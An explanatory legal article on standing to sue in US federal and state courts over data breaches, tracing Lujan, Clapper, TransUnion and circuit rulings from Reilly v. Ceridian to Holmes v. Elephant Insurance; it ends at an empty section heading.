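# Standing to sue over data breaches in US federal courts, and over personal data exposed through AI training

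## What a plaintiff must show to sue in federal court

Standing is the requirement that a person who brings a lawsuit have a real stake in its outcome. In US federal courts, it comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits those courts to "Cases" and "Controversies". If the plaintiff lacks standing, a federal judge cannot decide who was in the right. Standing is often an obstacle in data breach suits. Deucher (2023), in *Data Breach Standing*, cites a study of 16,773 cyber-related cases in which courts dismissed at least 2,223 for lack of standing.

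A typical dispute starts when a company writes to tell a customer that hackers broke into its database and took her name, date of birth and Social Security number, which American lenders, employers and tax authorities use to identify people. Nobody has opened an account in her name, and no money is missing. She sues, arguing that the company was careless and that she now faces a risk of identity theft, and the company answers that she has lost nothing.

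### The three-part test

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the standard statement of the test in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The plaintiff bears the burden of showing three things. She must have an "injury in fact". The injury must be fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct, and not to the independent action of some third party. And it must be likely, not merely speculative, that a ruling in her favor would redress the injury.

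Injury in fact requires a harm that is concrete, particularized, and actual or imminent. A harm is concrete if it really exists. Physical and financial harms qualify easily, and an intangible harm can qualify if it is close to one that courts have traditionally remedied, such as the disclosure of private information. A harm is particularized if it affects the plaintiff personally. Hebert, Onderdonk and colleagues explain in *Adding Insult to Injury* that courts used to treat concreteness and particularization as one requirement, until the Supreme Court insisted in 2016 that courts assess them separately.

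A plaintiff in federal court must show that she was injured, not only that the defendant broke the law. The U.S. Supreme Court illustrated this in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) with a hypothetical factory in Maine that pollutes a neighbor's land in violation of a federal statute. The neighbor can sue, but a resident of Hawaii whom the pollution did not harm cannot, even if Congress has passed a law that lets anyone sue the factory and collect money.

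Harm that has not yet happened must be "imminent." The plaintiffs in *Lujan* were environmental groups whose members intended to return some day to observe endangered animals. The Court held that this intention was not enough without actual plans to go.

The customer with the letter can easily show that her injury is "particularized", since the hackers took her own number. Identity theft would be concrete, because victims lose money and time, but it has not happened yet. She must therefore either show that it is imminent or argue that losing control of the number is already a harm. The company can also dispute traceability, because a criminal, not the company, would commit the fraud, and he might have got her number from another breach.

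Redress depends on what she asks for. Money can make up for a fraudulent charge, but no court order will get the number back from the thieves. *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, a history of the case by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, describes a suit that failed on this third part. A mother sued a prosecutor for not prosecuting her child's father over unpaid support. The Supreme Court held that she lacked standing because a prosecution might have put the father in jail without producing any payment.

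### Clapper v. Amnesty International

The leading case on imminence concerned government surveillance. In 2008 Congress gave the government a new power to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without showing probable cause that each target was an agent of a foreign power. Instead, a special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, would approve the general procedures. A group of lawyers and of human rights, labor, legal and media organizations sued on the day the law was enacted. The law did not allow the government to target Americans, but these plaintiffs regularly communicated by phone and email with people abroad who might well interest an intelligence agency, such as the relatives of Guantánamo detainees. They asked the courts to declare the law unconstitutional and to forbid surveillance under it, but did not ask for money.

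They lost by five votes to four in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, broke their fear down into five steps, all of which had to come true:

1. The government would decide to target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts.
2. It would use the 2008 law to do so, and not one of its other surveillance powers.
3. The surveillance court would approve the procedures.
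4. The government would succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications.
5. The plaintiffs would be parties to the particular conversations it intercepted.

Alito called this a "highly attenuated chain of possibilities". The plaintiffs had no evidence about whom the government was targeting, and one journalist could say only that he had "no choice but to assume" it might be listening. The plaintiffs also failed to show traceability at the second step, because even if interception were certain, the government might have used some other power. The appeals court had required only an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of interception. Alito wrote that this standard was too lenient and that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending".

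The plaintiffs also argued that the precautions they were taking had already injured them. They avoided some calls and emails, spoke in generalities on others, and said they would have to travel abroad for conversations they could no longer risk by phone. The majority replied that plaintiffs "cannot manufacture standing merely by inflicting harm on themselves" out of fear of a harm that is not certainly impending. Otherwise anyone could get standing "for the price of a plane ticket", a phrase Alito took from a judge on the appeals court. On this reasoning, the burden of a precaution counts as an injury only if the threat it guards against would itself be enough for standing. That matters a great deal to breach victims, who often pay for credit monitoring or spend hours on the phone with banks.

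In footnote 5, the majority conceded that the Court's cases "do not uniformly require" literal certainty, and that it had sometimes found standing on a "substantial risk" of harm, which may give people good reason to spend money on avoiding it. The footnote cites a 2010 case in which alfalfa farmers feared that genetically engineered plants would contaminate their crops. The farmers had evidence that growers were already planting the engineered seed in all the major seed-producing areas, and that the bees that pollinate alfalfa range at least two to ten miles. The majority did not decide whether "substantial risk" is a different test from "certainly impending" (which it wrote as "clearly impending" in the footnote), because the surveillance plaintiffs failed under either.

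Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought the interceptions were about as likely as most things that common sense predicts. The surveillance court refused none of the government's 1,676 applications in 2011, and before 2008 the government had intercepted some 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails involving one plaintiff's client. Breyer also challenged the wording of the majority's rule, which SCOTUSblog traced to a 1923 natural gas case. The sentence he quoted from that year reads "If the injury is certainly impending that is enough", which makes certainty sufficient for standing but not necessary. In other cases the Court had accepted a "realistic danger" or a "reasonable probability". Breyer asked whether a court would turn away homeowners because their risk of a flood was 60 percent rather than 90 percent.

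The *Clapper* majority never put a number on how likely the harm must be, and a year later the Court made the ambiguity slightly worse. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), as Deucher notes, it joined the two wordings with "or". Lower courts could therefore read *Clapper* either way. According to Hebert and colleagues, many cited it when dismissing breach suits, while some appeals courts found that it supported standing.

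Both readings have some support. Alito stressed that the standing inquiry is "especially rigorous" when a court would have to rule on whether Congress or the President violated the Constitution, and a suit against a retailer over its passwords raises no such question. But in footnote 5 he also warned plaintiffs not to rely on speculation about the choices of independent actors, which include data thieves. The legal scholar Pushaw (2024) criticizes the standards for injury, traceability and redress as "so malleable that they can be easily manipulated" to suit a judge's wishes.

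### Evidence, remedies and liability

What a plaintiff must show depends on how far the case has gone. At the pleading stage, when the company asks the judge to dismiss her complaint, the judge takes the facts she alleges as true and decides whether they would establish standing. Under *Lujan*, general factual allegations can be enough. At summary judgment, when a party asks for a ruling without a trial, she needs affidavits or other evidence of specific facts, and at trial she must prove those facts.

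The *Clapper* plaintiffs lost at summary judgment, when they needed evidence to support standing. Most breach rulings come earlier, on motions to dismiss, before plaintiffs need that evidence. A ruling at that stage that a customer "has standing" usually means that her allegations would be enough if true, and the company can contest the facts later.

A plaintiff must also establish standing separately for each form of relief she wants, as the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in 2021. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A person who faces a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk of harm can seek one to prevent that harm. Damages are money for harm already suffered. The same customer may therefore have standing to seek one of these remedies but not the other.

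An injunction may not be easier for a breach plaintiff to get than damages. The danger she fears comes from copies the thieves already hold, which an order to encrypt the company's servers would not affect. To get an injunction, she would have to show that a second breach threatens the data the company still holds. *Clapper* was purely an injunction case. This drew little notice in breach litigation until *TransUnion*, where the Court held that a bare risk of future harm does not support a claim for damages.

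Standing is separate from liability. A customer who establishes standing under Article III must still prove that the company owed her a duty and broke it, and that the law gives her a remedy. A federal case against even a very careless company may end for lack of standing before the judge considers whether the company was careless.

### Circuits, and the way back to state court

Federal lawsuits start in district courts. Most appeals go to one of twelve regional appeals courts, called circuits: eleven numbered ones and one for the District of Columbia. A circuit's rulings bind the district courts in its region but not the other circuits. When two circuits answer the same legal question differently, the disagreement is called a circuit split. Only the Supreme Court can settle a split on a constitutional question for the whole country, and it chooses which cases to hear. Until it does, the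 same breach and the same form letter can support a federal suit in one state but not in another. The circuits split over the risk of identity theft in the decade after 2011.

Article III binds only the federal courts. A federal judge who finds no standing does not decide the merits, so the customer can usually file again in state court if the deadline has not passed. If she began in state court and the company moved the case to federal court, the federal judge sends it back. Companies that win on standing therefore sometimes have to defend the same claims in state court.

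State courts have their own standing rules, though, and these are not always looser. In the Illinois Supreme Court's *Petta v. Christie Business Holding Co., P.C.* (2025), Rebecca Petta sued her clinic in state court from the start. The clinic had written to her in March 2022 that an intruder had access to one of its business email accounts for about five weeks the previous summer, apparently to intercept a vendor transaction. The account "MAY have contained" her Social Security number and insurance information, and the clinic knew of no misuse. Petta sought damages for herself and other patients, including the cost of financial monitoring. She also alleged that someone had applied for a loan at an Ohio bank using her phone number and city, but another person's name.

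The trial judge thought the loan application gave Petta standing but dismissed the case because Illinois law did not recognize her claims. An appellate court upheld the dismissal on the ground that she lacked standing, and the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously agreed in January 2025. Illinois requires an actual or threatened injury that is "distinct and palpable", fairly traceable to the defendant, and substantially likely to be prevented or redressed by the relief the plaintiff wants. The court held that an increased risk of harm does not meet that test in a complaint for money damages. It relied on earlier Illinois decisions and also cited federal ones, including *TransUnion*, although Article III did not bind it. The court found that the loan application was not fairly traceable to the defendant because anyone could have found Petta's phone number and city in a public directory.

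Petta's facts were weaker than those of the customer whose number hackers are known to have taken, because her clinic had said only that an intruder might have seen the data. The court relied on that. A plaintiff with a confirmed theft could try to distinguish the case, but she would still have difficulty establishing standing in Illinois, because two of the Illinois decisions that the court cited had rejected the risk of identity theft itself as too speculative.

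## 2011 to 2021: appeals courts divide over the risk of identity theft

### Reilly v. Ceridian (2011)

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, decided *Reilly v. Ceridian* more than a year before *Clapper*. Ceridian ran payrolls for other businesses, so it held their employees' Social Security numbers, birth dates and bank details. In December 2009 an unknown hacker got into its system and may have reached the records of about 27,000 employees at 1,900 companies, according to Pa. Cases' *Reilly et al v. Ceridian* (2011), a digest of the ruling. Ceridian notified the people affected and offered them a year of free credit monitoring. Two employees of a law firm, a former Ceridian customer, sued over the increased risk of identity theft, the cost of watching their credit, and emotional distress.

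The court held that they lacked standing. Their fear depended on assuming that the hacker had read, copied and understood the data, intended to commit crimes with it, and was able to use it against them, according to the opinion as quoted by the law firm Severson & Werson. The judges wrote that they could not describe the injury "without beginning our explanation with the word 'if'". The court already required harm to be "certainly impending", the phrase that *Clapper* later made famous.

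The second and third assumptions concern what a criminal will do in the future, much like the steps in *Clapper*, but the first concerns the past. By the time of the suit, the hacker had either copied the files or not, and nobody knew which. An employee cannot find out, because any record of the intrusion is on the company's computers. The court counted this uncertainty against the plaintiffs on a motion to dismiss, which left a company that never learned what the hacker did better off than one that investigated and found out.

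### Remijas v. Neiman Marcus (2015)

The Seventh Circuit, based in Chicago, reached the opposite result in a case with much better evidence of theft. Between July and October 2013, malware in the systems of Neiman Marcus, a luxury department store, tried to collect customers' card numbers. The malware may have exposed about 350,000 cards, and the company knew that criminals had used 9,200 of them. The company said the hackers had not obtained Social Security numbers or birth dates. Four customers sued on behalf of everyone whose card might have been exposed. Two reported fraudulent charges, but Hilary Remijas, the first named plaintiff, reported only that she had shopped there.

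In *Remijas v. Neiman Marcus Group, LLC* (2015), Chief Judge Diane Wood held that the 9,200 customers who had been reimbursed for fraudulent charges had still suffered an actual injury, because they had lost time disputing charges and changing automatic payments. Her ruling on the other customers depended on an inference about the hackers' motive. "Why else would hackers break into a store's database", she asked, if not to make fraudulent charges or assume customers' identities sooner or later? The *Clapper* plaintiffs could only suspect that someone was listening to them, whereas Neiman Marcus did not dispute that the breach had happened. The court therefore found the risk substantial enough at the pleading stage, and it also counted the money customers spent guarding against that risk as an injury.

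The opinion's use of *Clapper* is weak in one place, because it cites the case for a standard that the Supreme Court had rejected there as too lenient. Wood wrote that customers need not wait for fraud because there was an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of it. She also relied on the "substantial risk" wording in *Clapper*'s footnote 5, so the ruling does not depend entirely on the rejected standard.

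Wood also treated the store's offer of a year's free credit monitoring as evidence of risk, reasoning that the store probably would not have made it if customers could safely ignore the danger. Such an offer is a poor way to tell a serious breach from a minor one. Ceridian and the hospital in the next case both made the same offer, and both won. A company may also make the offer to keep its customers' goodwill, and it will be more reluctant to do so if courts treat the offer as evidence against it. The Fourth Circuit later refused to infer risk from such an offer. The Washington Legal Foundation (2017) told defendants that plaintiffs in that circuit could no longer rely on these offers.

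On traceability, Neiman Marcus argued that the fraud might have come from Target or another store that hackers hit around the same time. Wood compared this to a 1948 California case in which a man was shot on a quail hunt and could not tell which of his companions had hit him. That court made the hunters prove who was responsible. For standing, it was enough that Neiman Marcus had admitted the exposure and warned its customers. The company's argument perhaps deserved more attention than it got. Melissa Frank, one of the two plaintiffs with fraudulent charges, described using her card at the store in December 2013, weeks after the malware stopped collecting numbers, but Wood did not discuss the dates.

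The customers also argued that they had overpaid for goods because the store skimped on security, and that their personal information was property they had lost. Wood was doubtful about both theories, and the court declined to base standing on either.

### Beck v. McDonald (2017)

*Beck* joined two suits by veterans against a government hospital in South Carolina. In February 2013 a laptop attached with Velcro to a lung-testing machine disappeared. It held unencrypted data on about 7,400 patients. In July 2014 the hospital discovered that four boxes of pathology reports, covering about 2,000 patients, were missing. Neither the laptop nor the boxes were recovered, according to Midpage's *Richard Beck v. Robert McDonald*.

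The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, held that the veterans lacked standing because there was no sign that anyone had wanted the data. A person who steals a laptop may want only the laptop, and a missing box may have been misplaced. Data Protection Report's *Fourth Circuit weighs in on what constitutes injury-in-fact in data breach cases* (2017) observes that other circuits had also distinguished lost or stolen objects from hacking, where a court can infer the thief's purpose from the act.

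The veterans could also rely less on inference than the Neiman Marcus customers, because they had been through extensive discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, and had found nothing to show that anyone had opened or misused the records. Three to four years had passed since the losses. The court thought this made identity theft less likely, which is reasonable if a thief wants quick money. But it also means that a plaintiff's case can weaken while she waits for the harm she must prove. Wood had noted in *Remijas* that a longer gap between a breach and a fraud also makes it easier for the company to blame some other breach.

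### Attias v. CareFirst (2017)

In June 2014 an intruder got into 22 computers at CareFirst, a health insurer with about a million customers in Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia, and reached a customer database. CareFirst discovered the breach ten months later, and seven customers sued. The company said the database held names, birth dates, email addresses and subscriber numbers, but no Social Security or credit card numbers. The trial judge dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not explained how anyone could steal an identity without those.

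The D.C. Circuit reversed. Judge Thomas Griffith wrote that the complaint did allege the theft of Social Security and card numbers, and that the other data would be enough even without them. With a subscriber number, a fraudster could get medical treatment in a customer's name, which might use up her insurance or put someone else's diagnosis in her records. The opinion is reprinted in CareFirst's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2017), the company's request for Supreme Court review.

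Griffith then compared the case with *Clapper*, where nobody could show that any link in the chain of events leading to harm had yet happened. Here a thief had already deliberately taken the data, so the harm depended only on what he did next. It was plausible to infer that he had "both the intent and the ability to use that data for ill". These are the second and third assumptions in *Reilly*, and the D.C. Circuit was willing to infer both from the break-in. Griffith wrote that the risk existed "simply by virtue of the hack and the nature of the data".

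The court also rejected the argument that the thief, not the company, causes the harm. Accepting it would have ended nearly every breach suit. Traceability does not require the defendant to be the most immediate cause. The court assumed for standing purposes that CareFirst had been careless, so the injury was fairly traceable to it.

CareFirst objected that the court had asked only whether harm was plausible, an even weaker test than the one *Clapper* rejected. This somewhat misstates the ruling, which required a plausible allegation of a *substantial* risk. Still, beyond the theft itself, the plaintiffs had offered little to show how large the risk was. In answer to Wood's question about why else hackers would steal data, CareFirst cited press reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were suspected of an attack on Anthem, another health insurer. A foreign intelligence service may want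 records on Americans and have no interest in their credit. That possibility weakens the inference that the hackers intend fraud, at least when the target is a health insurer, but a judge can hardly assume it when the intruder is unknown and the complaint gets the benefit of the doubt.

The customers had won on standing, but the trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia later rejected two of their three remaining claims in *Attias et al v. CareFirst, Inc. et al* (2023). He let the third, a contract claim, continue on evidence he called "thin".

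### How often breaches lead to identity theft

Two courts that ruled against plaintiffs in 2017 relied on statistics the plaintiffs had supplied. In *Beck*, the veterans alleged that 33 percent of health-related data breaches result in identity theft. According to Fenwick's *The Fourth Circuit Limits Standing to Bring Data Breach Cases*, the Fourth Circuit replied that even if this was true, more than 66 percent of the affected veterans would suffer no harm.

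That reply treats the share of breaches that lead to identity theft as if it were the share of patients who suffer it. If a third of breaches lead to at least one identity theft, the risk to any one patient could be far lower than a third. If criminals defrauded one patient in a hundred in each of those breaches, the average patient's risk would be about one in 300 (assuming breaches of equal size). The figure also covers health breaches in general, so it is weak evidence of the risk from a missing laptop that may not have been stolen for its data.

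The veterans' number was therefore weaker evidence than the court assumed. The court's answer was also weak, because it accepted the number and still found it too low. A one-in-three chance of identity theft would worry most people. The court replied that two thirds would escape, which implies that a "substantial" risk must be greater than one in three, a threshold that *Clapper* never set.

The Eighth Circuit, which covers much of the Midwest, decided the other case, *In re SuperValu*, four weeks after *Attias*. Hackers had twice put malware into a grocery group's card-processing systems in 2014, affecting more than 1,000 stores. Sixteen customers sued, but only one, Holmes, reported misuse of his card. The court let him continue and held that the others had not shown a substantial risk of identity theft. They had cited a 2007 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates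 for Congress. But Hogan Lovells' *8th Circuit affirms standing as barrier in data breach class actions* recounts that the GAO knew of only four breaches that had led to identity theft among the 24 largest reported between January 2000 and June 2005.

Four in 24 is about 17 percent, but this figure counts breaches and does not measure how many people in each were defrauded. It also covers only known cases. A victim often cannot tell which breach a thief used, and the report's title includes the phrase "the Full Extent is Unknown". The most recent breach in the sample was nine years old when hackers hit SuperValu. The study shows that a plaintiff must do more than point out that breaches sometimes lead to identity theft, but it does not establish that card numbers stolen by malware in 2014 were safe. The Eighth Circuit left open the possibility that later evidence would support such claims.

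Wood had cited the same GAO report in *Remijas* to support the opposite side, quoting its statement that thieves may hold stolen data for a year or more before using it, and that fraud may continue for years once the data is on the web. The two passages are compatible, because most large breaches had led to no detected fraud, but any fraud that does occur may come long after the breach.

The figure from Neiman Marcus is probably the best in any of these cases, because it counts cards in the breach at issue. There, 9,200 of the 350,000 cards, or 2.6 percent, were misused. This is strong evidence that the thieves meant to commit fraud, but the remaining customers' risk could have been higher or lower than 2.6 percent. The thieves might have only begun to use the cards, or the banks might have cancelled the rest. In *Whalen v. Michaels Stores* (2017), the Second Circuit found no plausible threat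 of future fraud to a shopper who had promptly cancelled her stolen card and whose birth date and Social Security number were not in the stolen data.

### McMorris v. Carlos Lopez (2021)

The last of the five cases involved no theft. Carlos Lopez & Associates provides mental health services to veterans and their families. In June 2018 an employee accidentally emailed everyone at the company, about 65 people, a spreadsheet of staff members' personal details, including Social Security numbers. Devonne McMorris, whose details were in the spreadsheet, sued.

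The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that a risk of identity theft can support standing but that McMorris had not shown enough of one. Judge Richard Sullivan drew three factors from earlier rulings, which LexPlug's *McMorris v. Carlos Lopez & Assocs., LLC* summarizes:

1. Whether someone deliberately targeted the data.
2. Whether anyone has misused any part of it, even if the victim was not the plaintiff.
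3. Whether the data is sensitive enough to make identity theft or fraud likely.

McMorris met only the third factor. The court would not presume, without evidence, that colleagues who received a spreadsheet by mistake wanted to commit fraud. The steps she had taken to protect herself could not count as an injury either, under the rule in *Clapper* about self-inflicted costs.

Sullivan also wrote that the circuits were not really split. In his view, no appeals court had ruled out standing based on the risk of identity theft, and the courts that found no standing had done so on the facts of their cases. But the Fourth Circuit in *Beck* had called the appeals courts "divided", and the First Circuit had written in 2012 of "some disarray".

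### Whether the circuits really disagreed

The three factors give these results for the earlier cases, with *SuperValu* added:

| Case | Deliberate theft of data | Known misuse | Data | Standing from risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reilly* | Hacker broke in; unknown if he took data | None | Social Security numbers, bank details | No |
| *Remijas* | Yes | 9,200 cards | Card numbers | Yes |
| *Beck* | No sign of it | None | Patient data, pathology reports | No |
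| *Attias* | Yes | Two customers alleged it; court did not rely on it | Subscriber numbers; Social Security numbers disputed | Yes |
| *SuperValu* | Yes | One customer | Card numbers | No |

Sullivan was right about much of this. *Remijas* and *Beck* had different outcomes because *Remijas* involved hackers and thousands of frauds, while *Beck* involved a missing laptop. *McMorris* is similar to *Beck*. Fenwick's *Appellate Court Lowers Pleading Requirements for Standing in Optometrists Data Breach Suit* describes a later case in which the Fourth Circuit explained *Beck* by the lack of misuse. Inside Class Actions' *Data Breach and the Dark Web* (2022) reports that the Third Circuit said in 2022 that *Reilly* had never set a bright-line rule against such claims. CareFirst overstated the position when it told the Supreme Court that the Third, Fourth and Eighth Circuits all required actual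 harm.

*Reilly* and *Attias* are harder to reconcile. In both, an unknown hacker got into a company's system, and neither court relied on any misuse of the data. The data in *Reilly* was, if anything, more useful to a thief. One possible distinction is that the CareFirst customers alleged an actual theft, while Ceridian's hacker might have copied nothing. But the Third Circuit also refused to presume that the hacker had criminal intentions or the means to carry them out, and the D.C. Circuit presumed both. The two courts therefore disagreed on a question of law, which is whether a judge may infer these things from a break-in before any evidence is in.

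*SuperValu* raises the same problem. The Eighth Circuit accepted that hackers had stolen card data and still found no substantial risk. The scale of known misuse distinguishes *Remijas*, but Wood's main argument was about why hackers steal, which applies equally to data stolen from a grocery chain. The courts also disagreed about how likely the harm must be, and differences in the facts can't reconcile their positions. Wood thought an "objectively reasonable likelihood" sufficient, while the Fourth Circuit wrote in *Beck* that an event can be "reasonably likely" and still not be imminent. The Fourth Circuit has the better reading of *Clapper* on this point, though the Seventh Circuit could have reached the same result in *Remijas* under "substantial risk" alone.

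Federal courts reached different results over the same breach at CareFirst. The company pointed out that trial judges in Maryland and Illinois had dismissed suits over it in 2016, before the D.C. Circuit allowed another to proceed. The Illinois judge applied *Remijas* but read it to require that some misuse had already occurred.

The Supreme Court declined to review *Reilly* in 2012 and *Beck* in June 2017. It also rejected petitions from CareFirst in 2018 and, in 2019, from Zappos, an online shoe retailer whose customers the Ninth Circuit had allowed to sue after a hack. Such refusals set no precedent and are not rulings on who was right, so the appeals courts remained divided.

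## 2021 to 2026: from the risk of identity theft to the disclosure itself

### TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021)

In June 2021, two months after *McMorris*, the Supreme Court decided a case about credit reports that changed how both sides argue breach suits. TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold businesses a service that checked customers against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, so it flagged people who shared a name with someone on the list. Sergio Ramirez learned he had been flagged when a car dealer refused to sell to him. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files contained a misleading alert.

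The Court held by five votes to four that 1,853 of them could seek damages over the alerts and the other 6,332 could not. Justice Brett Kavanaugh looked for a close, though not necessarily exact, match to their injury among the harms that American courts have traditionally remedied, and found it in defamation, the wrong of damaging someone's reputation with a false statement. TransUnion had sent the alerts about the 1,853 to other businesses, which could then suspect them of terrorism. For the other 6,332, both sides agreed that TransUnion had sent nothing to a potential creditor during the period in question, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the decision. Kavanaugh compared their alerts to a defamatory letter left in the writer's desk drawer, which cannot hurt anyone's reputation because no outsider reads it.

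The 6,332 plaintiffs also argued that TransUnion might have sent out their alerts at any moment. According to Greenberg Traurig's *No Concrete Harm, No Standing*, the Court accepted that such a risk can sometimes support an injunction, but these plaintiffs wanted only damages, which risk alone does not support. One reason, according to Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021), is that courts can tell in hindsight whether the harm happened. Kavanaugh gave the example of a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. She ordinarily cannot sue over the crash that did not occur.

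The example fits a stolen Social Security number poorly, because the woman's danger ends when she gets home, while a thief can use the number for years. Still, a breach victim who seeks damages only for the risk of future fraud now has the same problem as the 6,332.

Victims have tried two arguments to get around this ruling. Some argue that the risk is already hurting them, through distress or the cost of precautions. The Court expressly left open whether distress could be enough for standing. Others argue that the disclosure is itself the injury, because Kavanaugh had named the disclosure of private information among the harms that courts traditionally remedy.

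### Distress and spending as present harm

The Third Circuit accepted the argument from present harm in *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022). In March 2020 a ransomware group called CLOP used phishing to get into ExecuPharm's systems. It took employees' Social Security numbers, bank details, passports and tax forms, locked the servers and demanded a ransom. It later posted the files on the dark web. Jennifer Clemens bought credit monitoring beyond the free year that ExecuPharm offered, changed banks and spent time checking her accounts, according to Midpage's *Jennifer Clemens v. ExecuPharm Inc*. She also alleged emotional distress.

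The trial judge relied on *Reilly* and dismissed the suit. Judge Greenaway (2022), writing for the appeals court in *Jennifer Clemens v ExecuPharm*, revived it. Under his standard, as Archer's *A Different Sort of Cyber Monday Deal* describes it, a substantial risk of identity theft is enough for standing if it has caused some additional harm that the plaintiff already feels. To judge the risk, he used nearly the same three factors as *McMorris*. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Recent Case*, he distinguished *Reilly* because Ceridian's hacker was unknown and might not have reached the data, whereas CLOP was notorious and had already published Clemens's files.

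That is a fair distinction, but known misuse mattered less as a factor than Greenaway suggested. He counted the ransom demand as misuse. Its victim was ExecuPharm, and the demand is weak evidence that anyone would borrow money in Clemens's name. The posting is much better evidence, because it let other criminals get the files.

The requirement of a present harm is also easy to meet, because almost anyone who gets such a letter can allege some worry or a few hours on the phone with a bank. *TransUnion* therefore probably keeps out few plaintiffs in the Third Circuit who can already show a substantial risk.

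The Second Circuit reached a similar result in *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023), after a targeted hack exposed a former employee's name and Social Security number. The Sedona Conference's *Data Privacy and Security Litigation Update* reports that the court treated both the risk of future harm and the money she spent protecting herself as concrete injuries.

### Two rulings on driver's license numbers

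Car insurers often let customers get a quote online by typing in a few details. Some of these websites filled in the driver's license number automatically, so anyone who knew a stranger's name, address and date of birth could get that person's number. Two appeals courts have ruled on breaches that plaintiffs traced to this feature, and they disagreed.

In *Baysal v. Midvale Indemnity Co.* (2023), a divided Seventh Circuit found no standing, although the same court had presumed in *Remijas* that hackers steal data to misuse it. It compared the plaintiffs' loss with public disclosure of private facts, the traditional wrong of publicizing true but private information. The court held that this wrong concerns embarrassing or intimate details, not neutral facts such as a license number, which people freely give to banks, insurers and hotels.

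The Fourth Circuit disagreed in October 2025, in a suit against Elephant Insurance. Hackers got into Elephant's network between March 26 and April 1, 2022, and compromised the license numbers of nearly three million people. The plaintiffs alleged that the hackers had used the quoting feature, but Elephant had not confirmed this. All four named plaintiffs said they had spent time checking their finances, and two, Christopher Holmes and Jaime Cardenas, also alleged that their numbers had appeared on the dark web. The trial judge dismissed all their claims.

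In *Christopher Holmes v. Elephant Insurance Company*, Judge Richardson (2025) wrote for a unanimous panel that Holmes and Cardenas could seek damages but the other two plaintiffs, Trinity Bias and Robert Shaw, could not. His reasoning turned on the harm that the law against publicizing private facts is meant to prevent. In his view, a person suffers that harm when information she has good reason to control closely becomes accessible to many people. Publicity is therefore essential. Telling a friend's secret to a few relatives may betray the friend, but it differs in kind from announcing it to a crowd.

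Holmes and Cardenas met this test because their numbers were on the dark web. It did not matter that Cardenas's number was for sale, since newspapers also charge their readers. Bias and Shaw did not meet the test because they could allege only that the hackers had their numbers, and a few hackers do not count as the public.

The line between the two pairs is clear, but it does not reflect the risk of harm very well. A thief who quietly sells a number to one competent fraudster may do more damage than one who lists it publicly among millions of others, yet only the public listing satisfies Richardson's test. The test also makes a plaintiff's standing depend on what she finds out. Holmes and Cardenas learned of the listings from credit monitoring services.

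Richardson wrote that he was joining the First, Second and Third Circuits. *Clemens* fits his theory because CLOP had posted the files. *Bohnak* fits less well, since the case notes describe exposure to an unauthorized third party and mention no public posting. The plaintiff in *Bohnak* might well have lost on this theory in the Fourth Circuit.

### Must the information be embarrassing?

The older examples support the Seventh Circuit's view. The *Restatement*, an influential summary of American common law, mentions sexual relations, family quarrels and humiliating illnesses. Richardson conceded that people readily hand their licenses to bartenders. But the *Restatement* also mentions income tax returns, which need not be embarrassing. And sharing information for one purpose doesn't make it public for every other purpose. In one of the *Restatement*'s examples, a woman lets doctors film her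 caesarean for medical students and can still sue if a commercial theater shows the film.

Richardson also relied on *TransUnion*. Kavanaugh had illustrated the disclosure of private information with a case about a law that made political candidates report how much of their own money they spent on their campaigns, which is hardly an intimate detail. Congress has also restricted the disclosure of license numbers in the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, which lets people sue over violations. Courts give Congress's judgment some weight, though it does not settle the question.

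His best argument may be about Social Security numbers. The Seventh Circuit implied in *Baysal* that publicizing them would be a concrete injury, yet they are just as neutral as license numbers. The court needs another reason to treat the two differently, and the obvious one is that Social Security numbers are more useful for fraud.

That reason is a problem for Richardson too. Unlike a tax return, a license number reveals almost nothing about a person's life, and people want to keep it from strangers mainly because a criminal could use it to impersonate them. When Richardson explained why the plaintiffs were justified in guarding their numbers, he cited their allegations about forged identities, bank accounts and fraudulent benefit claims. The risk of fraud therefore helps to make the disclosure an injury, even though he held elsewhere in the opinion that the same risk was too remote to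 be an injury itself. He answered, "Different aspects of standing look to different facts." That is coherent, but it makes the new theory less independent of the old one than it first appears.

### Must the defendant have disclosed it?

Elephant also objected that it had disclosed nothing, since criminals had posted the numbers. A person who sues for publicizing private facts must prove that the defendant publicized them. Elephant cited *TransUnion*, where the 6,332 class members lost because publication was "essential to liability" for defamation.

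Richardson replied that courts should compare harms, not the legal elements of a claim. Publication mattered in *TransUnion* because a falsehood damages a reputation only when other people hear it. The harm to the owner of a license number does not depend in the same way on who publicized it. He gave the example of a person accidentally locked in a storage closet for a day. She may lose a false imprisonment case because the claim generally requires intent, but she has still suffered the harm of being confined.

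Elephant renewed the argument in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which it filed with the Supreme Court in March. It objected that the ruling let people sue over harm that arose, in Richardson's words, "through no fault or action of the defendant". It said that no other appeals court had gone so far, and that a plaintiff must have standing against the particular defendant she sues. It also argued that the dark web is not open to the public, because users need special software to reach it.

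Richardson has the stronger argument, because Elephant's link to the injury concerns traceability, not the kind of harm the plaintiffs suffered. That link is not hard to see if Elephant's website gave license numbers to anyone who entered a name and a birthday. Elephant can still argue later in the case that it broke no duty.

The petition also raised the question of whether neutral information can qualify, on which the conflict with *Baysal* was clear. The parties then settled, and the Court dismissed the petition in May 2026 without ruling on either question.

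### Why the risk theory still failed in Holmes

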